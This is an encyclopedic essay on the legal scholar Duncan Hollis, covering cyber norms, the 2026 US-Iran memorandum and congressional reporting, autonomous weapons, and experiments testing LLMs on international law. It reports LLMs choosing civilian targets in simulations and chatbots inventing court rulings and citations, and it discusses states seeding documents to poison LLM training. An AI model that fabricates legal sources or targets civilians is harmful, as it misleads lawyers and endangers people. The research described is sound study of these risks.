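The first statement came out early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its signatories said that international law prohibits a state from conducting cyber operations that seriously harm essential medical services in another state. They also said that once a state knows, or should know, about such an operation from its territory, it must do what it feasibly can to stop it. This second duty resembles part of the e-SOS that Hollis proposed in 2011, but he presented the e-SOS as a new rule, while the signatories considered their duty existing law. Some governments, including Britain's, doubt that customary international law yet includes a general duty of this kind for cyberspace. A statement by law professors can't settle that question, although governments may adopt its wording.

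The Process was still running in July 2026, when Hollis helped organize a session at Oxford on "prepositioning", in which a state gains access to another country's power or water systems in peacetime so that it can disrupt them later. The practice is difficult for lawyers because it has not yet caused any damage. His article on the subject is due in 2027.

Since October 2017 Hollis has also been a paid consultant to Microsoft's digital diplomacy program, which deals with governments on cybersecurity. Microsoft's president had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" earlier that year. The company has a commercial interest in rules against governments hacking its products, and presumably less interest in rules that would make software companies pay for insecure ones. Hollis discloses the consulting in his CV and in author notes. It is relevant to his later work on norms, including a 2021 chapter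 he wrote with Jan Neutze, who worked at Microsoft. It cannot explain his earlier views, because he had already written about cyberspace for a decade, and his e-SOS proposal would have placed duties on internet companies.

### Advising governments and testifying

Hollis has sat on the State Department's Advisory Committee on International Law, which advises the office where he once worked, since 2022. In 2024 he advised the U.S. delegation to the UN's open-ended working group on cyber issues, the successor to the group that Russia had proposed. He has also served as an outside treaty expert for UN talks on reforming how foreign investors bring claims against states. For the American Law Institute's new *Restatement* of foreign relations law, he has served as an adviser on the international agreements section.

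Hollis and Camino Kavanagh of King's College London used a $250,000 grant from the Hewlett Foundation to run a yearly course in Valencia, Spain, for cyber ambassadors and other officials without technical training. The grant covered 2020 to 2025, and the course has since continued with other funding.

His CV lists expert work in four proceedings, all connected with investors' claims against states. Two concern the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska's dispute with Montenegro. Hollis testified in the arbitration in 2018 and gave expert evidence in a related Swedish court case in 2022. In the other two, from 2025 and 2026, investors are suing Spain in federal court in Washington to enforce arbitration awards. He does not specify which side hired him in any of the four.

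### Is the Iran memorandum a treaty?

During Donald Trump's second term, Hollis began writing more often for general readers about American agreements. *Trump’s Russia-Ukraine Deal Will Be Null and Void*, published in Foreign Policy in May 2025, sets out his argument that international law treats a peace treaty obtained by unlawful force as void, even if Ukraine signs it. He proposed having the UN Security Council approve the deal and wanted it involved early. Russia has a veto there but would be unlikely to use it against a deal it had just won.

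That September he and Gregory Fox compared Trump's approach to treaties with that of medieval monarchs. They warned of "the death of the entire U.S. treaty system", as quoted in Temple Law's *Is Trump Taking Treaties Back to the Middle Ages?*

In June 2026 he had a real text to examine, a three-page, 14-point memorandum of understanding that the presidents of the United States and Iran signed on June 17. The two countries had been at war since February 28. The memorandum declared an end to military operations and gave both sides 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The United States promised to start lifting its naval blockade and to waive sanctions on Iranian oil at once. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear program as it was until the final deal. They also agreed to settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting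 it inside the country under international supervision.

Hollis did not think the text of the June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran showed whether it was a treaty. International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, an analysis by the former State Department lawyer Orde Kittrie, reports that he called it "poorly drafted" and its status "decidedly murky". Verbs such as "undertake" and "agree" suggest a binding text, and the two presidents' signatures weakly suggest the same. But the memorandum lacks the usual closing clauses on when an agreement takes effect, how the parties can amend or end it, and how they will resolve disputes. Hollis suggested that the two governments jointly announce what kind of document they believed they had signed, much as his OAS Guidelines recommend.

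Others disagreed about whether the evidence suggests a binding agreement. Kittrie reports in an analysis for the International Law and Security Forum that legal analysts had called the memorandum non-binding, probably non-binding and possibly binding. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) describes the opening words "have jointly agreed" as a possible sign of an informal legal agreement. Under U.S. law, the State Department's Legal Adviser decides whether the memorandum is binding.

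A side that broke the memorandum would be legally responsible to the other only if it is a treaty. Naaman (2026) argues in *Reparations by Another Name* that the memorandum's plan for at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran engages the law on reparations between states. That argument is harder to make if the memorandum created no legal obligations.

### What Congress must be told

The memorandum's status matters much less for the duty to inform Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the State Department to report only binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate. Presidents could avoid this requirement by making non-binding deals, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. An amendment that took effect in 2023 extended the requirement to significant non-binding agreements. The amendment also requires monthly reports, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes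 must include signed agreements that are not yet in force.

Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, examined how well the department had complied. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 311 agreements reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 88 of them non-binding. The department reported 90 of the 311 late, by an average of 2.3 months, and according to Hollis it published nearly half of the agreements after the 120-day deadline. It justified every non-binding agreement on the same general legal ground, the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs.

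Hollis had worked in the office responsible for these reports and was surprised to find it still using a database he had used more than twenty years earlier. He blamed incentives more than software, because officials build careers by negotiating agreements and get little credit for reporting them. The department accepted five of the auditors' seven recommendations but objected to asking other agencies to confirm that they had reported everything. Hollis thought the department's record did not justify giving it the benefit of the doubt.

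He also believed that the situation had worsened since the audit period. In March 2026 the Lawfare Institute, which publishes the site where his article appeared, sued the department. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, the institute alleged that the department had stopped publishing required texts and legal justifications in July 2025, after staff cuts.

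A second law, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, applies to Iran. Congress passed it in 2015 to review Obama's deal, and it never expired. It covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear program, binding or not. Within five days, the president must send Congress the text and all related documents, an assessment by the Secretary of State of whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and a certification that the agreement meets American non-proliferation goals and does not endanger national security. For 30 days after the submission, the president may not relax sanctions that Congress has imposed.

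The administration sent Congress the memorandum on June 18 and suspended oil sanctions on June 22. Hollis and Kittrie, who disagree about Iran policy, argued in *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the suspension appeared to break the 30-day rule. They found no sign that the administration had submitted the assessment or the certification. Vice President Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements", some of them oral, and another official reportedly mentioned a side letter on nuclear inspections. Congress should have received those as well.

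The administration apparently relied on an unpublished Justice Department opinion that some or all of the law did not apply. It might argue that the memorandum was mainly a ceasefire and left the nuclear terms for later. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the statute, which covers any agreement "related to" the nuclear program, because Iran had promised to leave the program unchanged.

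Just Security published a different objection, which accepted that the law applied but argued that Congress should repeal it, because delaying promised sanctions relief by about 35 days could end the diplomacy before it had properly begun. This is a stronger argument than denying that the law applies, but the president still has to wait until Congress repeals it.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that cites Hollis, objected from the other side that telling Congress about an agreement is not the same as getting its consent. Hollis and Kittrie asked only that the administration comply or explain its reasoning, so that Congress could decide what to do. By July 14, before the 30 days were over, the United States and Iran were fighting again, and People's Daily Online's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reported that each accused the other of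 violating the memorandum first.

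## Autonomous weapons and language models, 2015–2026

In October 2015, Hollis hosted a one-day workshop on autonomous technology and the law of war, held by Temple's law school and the International Committee of the Red Cross. He explained in Opinio Juris' *Autonomous Legal Reasoning* that experts on cyberwar, drones and fully autonomous weapons usually met separately, although all three technologies can operate without direct human control. He wanted to bring these experts together. A U.S. Defense Department research program partly funded the workshop.

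Hollis's own paper for the workshop, *Setting the Stage* (2016), is a short essay on international humanitarian law (IHL) in which he mostly asks questions. IHL governs conduct in armed conflict regardless of who started it. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Hollis started from the Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

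Most lawyers asked whether an autonomous weapon could comply with international humanitarian law. Hollis also asked what happens to law when people no longer do the reasoning, which he called "autonomous legal reasoning". He organized his essay around six questions Thomas Aquinas used to judge human acts: who, what, where, when, how and why.

### Could the law of war bind a machine?

The question of "who" is usually easy to answer, since international humanitarian law binds states and individuals. States must review new weapons to make sure they are lawful, and the people who use those weapons must do so lawfully. The debate about autonomy has therefore focused on how much control people keep. They may be "in the loop" and control the system as it operates, "on the loop" and able to stop it, or out of the loop altogether.

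Hollis suggested that IHL could also contain rules for the autonomous system itself. The law already treats corporations as persons and can hold them liable while their directors answer for their own duties. A weapon could likewise have obligations while the state, the designers and the operators kept theirs. He thought the unpredictability of these systems strengthened the case, because teams of programmers write millions of lines of code and none of them can be certain what the whole program will do.

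Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, had taken the opposite view at a Red Cross meeting in 2014. Hollis quotes Sassòli's view that "all rules of IHL are addressed only to human beings". Sassòli argued that the feasible precautions the law requires are those feasible for the people using the machine, whatever options the machine has. He also thought that only humans can deliberately break the rules they are given.

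Sassòli seems to have the stronger argument. Holding a corporation liable works because a court can take its money and its managers want to avoid that. A missile has no money or managers. A rule addressed to a missile would in practice be an instruction to its builders, whom the law can already regulate directly. Hollis concedes that corporations remain under human control in a way that autonomous systems may not, and that binding the machine would complicate the question of who is responsible for the harm. He claims only that scholars should compare the advantages and disadvantages instead of assuming the answer.

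### Malware, and three kinds of law

Hollis's argument about cyber operations is stronger, because it doesn't depend on future technology. Governments were discussing robots that physically kill people, and the 2012 U.S. policy on autonomous weapons expressly excluded cyberspace. But cyber operations can move too fast for people to supervise, and malware may already have come closer to full autonomy than any robot. Stuxnet infected industrial control systems around the world but attacked only those at one Iranian plant. The analyst Jason Healy called it the first autonomous weapon. Paul Walker, who wrote for the same symposium as Hollis, considered it semi-autonomous at most.

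On the question of "when", campaigners wanted an immediate ban, while scholars such as Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman preferred to adapt existing law gradually. Hollis pointed out a gap in that law. IHL's main protections for civilians apply only to an "attack", which lawyers usually define by its violent consequences. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* thought that a cyber operation causes damage only if someone has to replace physical parts. On that reading, an autonomous program that temporarily shut down a factory or a stock exchange would not be attacking it. The state would not have to review the program before using it, and the duty to distinguish would not stop the state from targeting civilians. Hollis worried that this would give states a reason to use such programs against civilians.

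Under "how", he divided IHL into rules, standards and principles. A rule specifies in advance what to do once certain facts exist. For example, soldiers may not pretend to negotiate under a flag of truce and then kill the enemy. A standard, such as proportionality, requires someone to weigh many circumstances, often after the event. Principles, such as humanity and military necessity, give general guidance without prescribing specific acts.

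Hollis expected machines to behave most predictably under rules, although rules adapt badly to new technology and principles adapt well. For standards, he thought a third party should judge whether the system had properly considered matters such as what was foreseeable. His expectation about rules makes sense for software that follows explicit instructions. It fits less well for large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to predict and produce language, like those behind ChatGPT. They can discuss a vague standard fluently and still break a fairly precise rule.

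Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three LLMs in charge of targeting in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, are no longer current, and a simulation leaves out most of what happens in a real command post. Still, the ban on attacking civilian objects is among the clearer parts of international humanitarian law.

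Hollis gave military, humanitarian and practical reasons for the law to deal with autonomy. Machines may process information faster than soldiers and make fewer mistakes about who is a civilian, and he argued that the technology is coming whether states want it or not. Bans on the crossbow and the submarine had failed, and some governments still used chemical weapons despite the ban on them. The chemical weapons example could also support a ban on autonomous weapons, since most governments obey the existing one. But Hollis did not argue against a ban, only that lawyers would still have work to do if states adopted one.

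### The talks in Geneva

Hollis thought people had paid too little attention to where questions about autonomous weapons should be settled. Campaigners hoped for a treaty conference like the one that banned landmines, while some governments preferred to interpret international humanitarian law for themselves. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Hollis noted that other bodies could take up the subject and might reach different results.

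The choice has mattered a great deal because the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed that it start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the week-long conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN secretary-general had wanted binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, though she granted that one could also see the glass as half empty.

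*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and an hour and a half later both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. The remaining text plans for an "instrument" that may or may not be binding. Hollis's OAS Guidelines advise governments to avoid this kind of vagueness. Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to seek one elsewhere.

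The talks have not moved toward Hollis's idea of binding the machines either. The objection to that idea now appears in news headlines, such as that of Stanciuc's report on the outcome of the talks, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

Armed forces have started using LLMs to help people choose targets. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes their use in Iran to identify and prioritize targets, and argues that the U.S. military has adopted them much faster than anyone can test them. If a person makes the final decision, the system doesn't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it. The Oxford Process, which Hollis helps to run, held a meeting on military AI in September 2025. By then he had also begun to study how LLMs might affect his own profession.

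### Asking ChatGPT what the law is

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wrote in 2020 about how machine learning might change international law. In *Large Language Models and International Law* (2025), Deeks and Hollis predicted five uses for LLMs. Lawyers could use them to identify customary international law, to interpret treaties and custom, and to draft new agreements and negotiating positions. They could also compare how governments had judged a particular act, such as the U.S. strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Courts and human rights bodies with too much to read could use LLMs to summarize their files.

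Customary law looked like an especially promising area for LLMs, because nobody can read everything that nearly 200 governments have done and said in dozens of languages. In practice, lawyers rely on a few well-documented states and on each other. Deeks and Hollis hoped that LLMs might "democratize" the search.

To find out, they questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI and compared the answers with their own knowledge. They began with a settled rule, the ban on torture. They then asked about a disputed claim, that custom prohibits the death penalty, and a false one, that states may claim a territorial sea of 15 nautical miles. Finally, they asked about technical problems, such as when a state is responsible for armed groups it supports. The ChatGPT queries produced more than forty pages in less than forty minutes.

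ChatGPT did well on questions about whether a rule existed. It affirmed the ban on torture, rejected a 15-mile territorial sea, and answered that customary law does not yet prohibit the death penalty. The professors tried to mislead it by suggesting that states with the death penalty were "persistent objectors", which are exempt from a customary rule because they opposed it while it was forming. ChatGPT correctly replied that widespread disagreement instead prevents a rule from forming at all. It also found a 2017 Nigerian statute on torture that Meta AI missed.

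Deeks and Hollis found problems when they asked the chatbots for sources. ChatGPT had listed Australia among the countries that objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea. As evidence, it cited documents showing that Australia claims 12 miles for itself, and it withdrew the statement about Australia when questioned further. Its only source for the views of ten countries in the Global South on state responsibility was a report about violence against gay and transgender people in Africa, which mentions the relevant legal test once. Meta AI invented an International Court of Justice ruling on the death penalty and described that court's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* as a U.S. Supreme Court case from 2001.

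Deeks and Hollis also asked ChatGPT how it decided what was customary law. Its answer described the textbook method of looking for state practice and *opinio juris*. When they asked for a technical explanation in a separate chat, the answer was that it predicts likely words from patterns in its training and does not weigh evidence. They found this second answer "telling". It matches how engineers describe these systems, but ChatGPT produced it in the same way as the first, so on its own it is weak evidence of how the system works. It is also partly out of date, because newer chatbots can search for documents and read them before answering.

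### Drafting a treaty in fifteen seconds

For the second experiment, Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT and Copilot to draft a treaty for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council that would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but apparently only as a political commitment.

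ChatGPT's draft prohibited automating the decision to launch. It allowed AI to advise people and to support early warning, as long as the warning systems stayed separate from command. For verification it proposed a UN mechanism, annual reports and inspections by independent experts. ChatGPT then listed eight arguments an American diplomat could use with China, such as the risk of cyberattacks on AI in nuclear systems. When the professors asked how the United States could show that it would not cheat, its suggestions included a domestic law against putting AI in American nuclear command.

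They also had ChatGPT draft an extradition treaty between the United States and China, which don't have one. Most of the draft was standard, but it included two clauses that are unusual in American treaties. One let a country refuse to hand over someone who might face the death penalty. The other barred extradition if the request was actually meant to punish a person for their race, religion or political opinion. Deeks and Hollis thought both clauses were sensible, given American concerns about Chinese courts.

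The first drafts took about fifteen seconds, while the professors thought they would have needed several days. They were impressed, probably with reason, but this test was easier than the first because a draft treaty only has to look reasonable to its reader, whereas a citation has to be real. The hard part would be getting China to sign a clause that implies it persecutes people, or getting any nuclear power to let inspectors examine its command systems.

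### How a wrong answer could become law

Deeks and Hollis derived four roles for LLMs from these experiments, including collaborator, confounder and creator. A *collaborator* summarizes the law and writes first drafts, at about the level of a student research assistant whose work must be checked. A *confounder* wastes a lawyer's time with false or irrelevant material, which happened most often when the questions were precise. A *creator* suggests treaty language and negotiating ideas that the lawyer had not thought of.

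The *corruptor* worried them most. It depends on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output and stop checking it. The bias may get worse as LLMs improve, because a lawyer who has seen ninety correct answers is less likely to check the next one.

Suppose a small foreign ministry asks an LLM whether customary international law requires states to do something, and the LLM wrongly answers yes. It may make this mistake because activists and professors have written far more about the subject than governments have, and its answer reflects how much was written more than the authority of those who wrote it. The ministry repeats the answer in a statement at the United Nations, and the statement becomes real evidence of what a state believes the law to be. If enough ministries do the same and act accordingly, the rule will exist. A shared mistake can change customary law because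 that law consists partly of what states believe, whereas a wrong answer about a statute leaves the statute unchanged.

Governments could also exploit this. A state that wanted wider rights at sea could fill the internet with documents asserting those rights, hoping that the next generation of LLMs would learn from them. The United Nations could build its own LLM from official records, but states write many of those records too.

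Deeks and Hollis admit that they have no data showing that LLMs favor activists and scholars over states. They describe the article as an initial survey, and they did not count errors or repeat their questions systematically. They also graded the answers themselves. Humans have long influenced custom in this way too. A footnote quotes the scholar Louis Sohn, who wrote that human rights law is really made by "the people that care", including professors. But a reader can look up who wrote a textbook and discount the author's opinions, which is much harder with an LLM.

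### Later tests, and the case against

The version of ChatGPT they used had been updated through July 2024, so its errors are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Later research shows better results on some legal work, though much of it also used models that are now old. For *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) entered ten briefs written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 in the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented case before the International Court of Justice. Judges who did not know that a machine had written the briefs scored them average to superior and gave a few nearly perfect marks, but their comments also revealed invented citations and shallow analysis.

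The wording of the request can also matter. Jack Nelson of Thompson Rivers University asked ChatGPT whether tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions, were "harmful contamination" when a spacecraft carrying them crashed on the Moon. According to the American Society of International Law's *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game*, ChatGPT gave a competent but unremarkable answer when told to act as an international lawyer, and a much more persuasive one when told to play a game in which the rules of treaty interpretation were cards and the judges were the audience. This was a single case, but it should worry anyone who wants a neutral reading, because the treaty was the same both times.

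In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but how sympathetic the defendant was did not. The opposite was true of the human judges.

The tests from 2026 are less direct. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5 and three other models forecast a term of U.S. Supreme Court decisions. The models got some aspects surprisingly right, but the usual measures overstated their performance. Results were worse on negotiation. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), from IFIT, an institute that advises on peace processes, found that six LLMs had improved over the previous year but that none reached the institute's passing score of 50 points. This result is a useful check on Deeks and Hollis's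 enthusiasm for ChatGPT as an adviser to diplomats. None of these studies repeats Deeks and Hollis's experiment on customary law.

Some critics object to using LLMs for legal interpretation even if their accuracy keeps improving. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a U.S. appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn that the way companies design and update chatbots invites misuse by legal interpreters, some of it intentional. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues, more basically, that a legitimate legal interpretation needs more than words on a page, and that supporters of LLMs have not plausibly explained what else it needs.

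In 2004, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a flight attendant's refusal to move a sick passenger away from smokers could be an "accident" under the Warsaw Convention on air travel. According to ChatGPT's output in Deeks and Hollis's experiments, people at the time would not have understood the word to cover such a failure to act. That may well be right about ordinary speech, but the Court's reading is the law because the Court had authority to decide.

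The usual reply is that people can use LLMs as a source of evidence and still make the decision themselves. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that LLMs give courts a cheap and accurate way to find out what the words of a contract ordinarily mean and how ambiguous they are. Judges already use dictionaries for this and still decide the case themselves. Waldon and colleagues accept a limited version of this reply, since they would allow LLMs alongside other tools. Deeks and Hollis give a similar answer when they compare ChatGPT to a student researcher.

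This reply works only if people do check, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they will. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman propose redesigning the screens judges use to work with LLMs, so that judges are less likely to rely on them uncritically. That might help in a national court, where the losing side can also appeal. But governments usually interpret international law for themselves, and often no court has the power to correct them.
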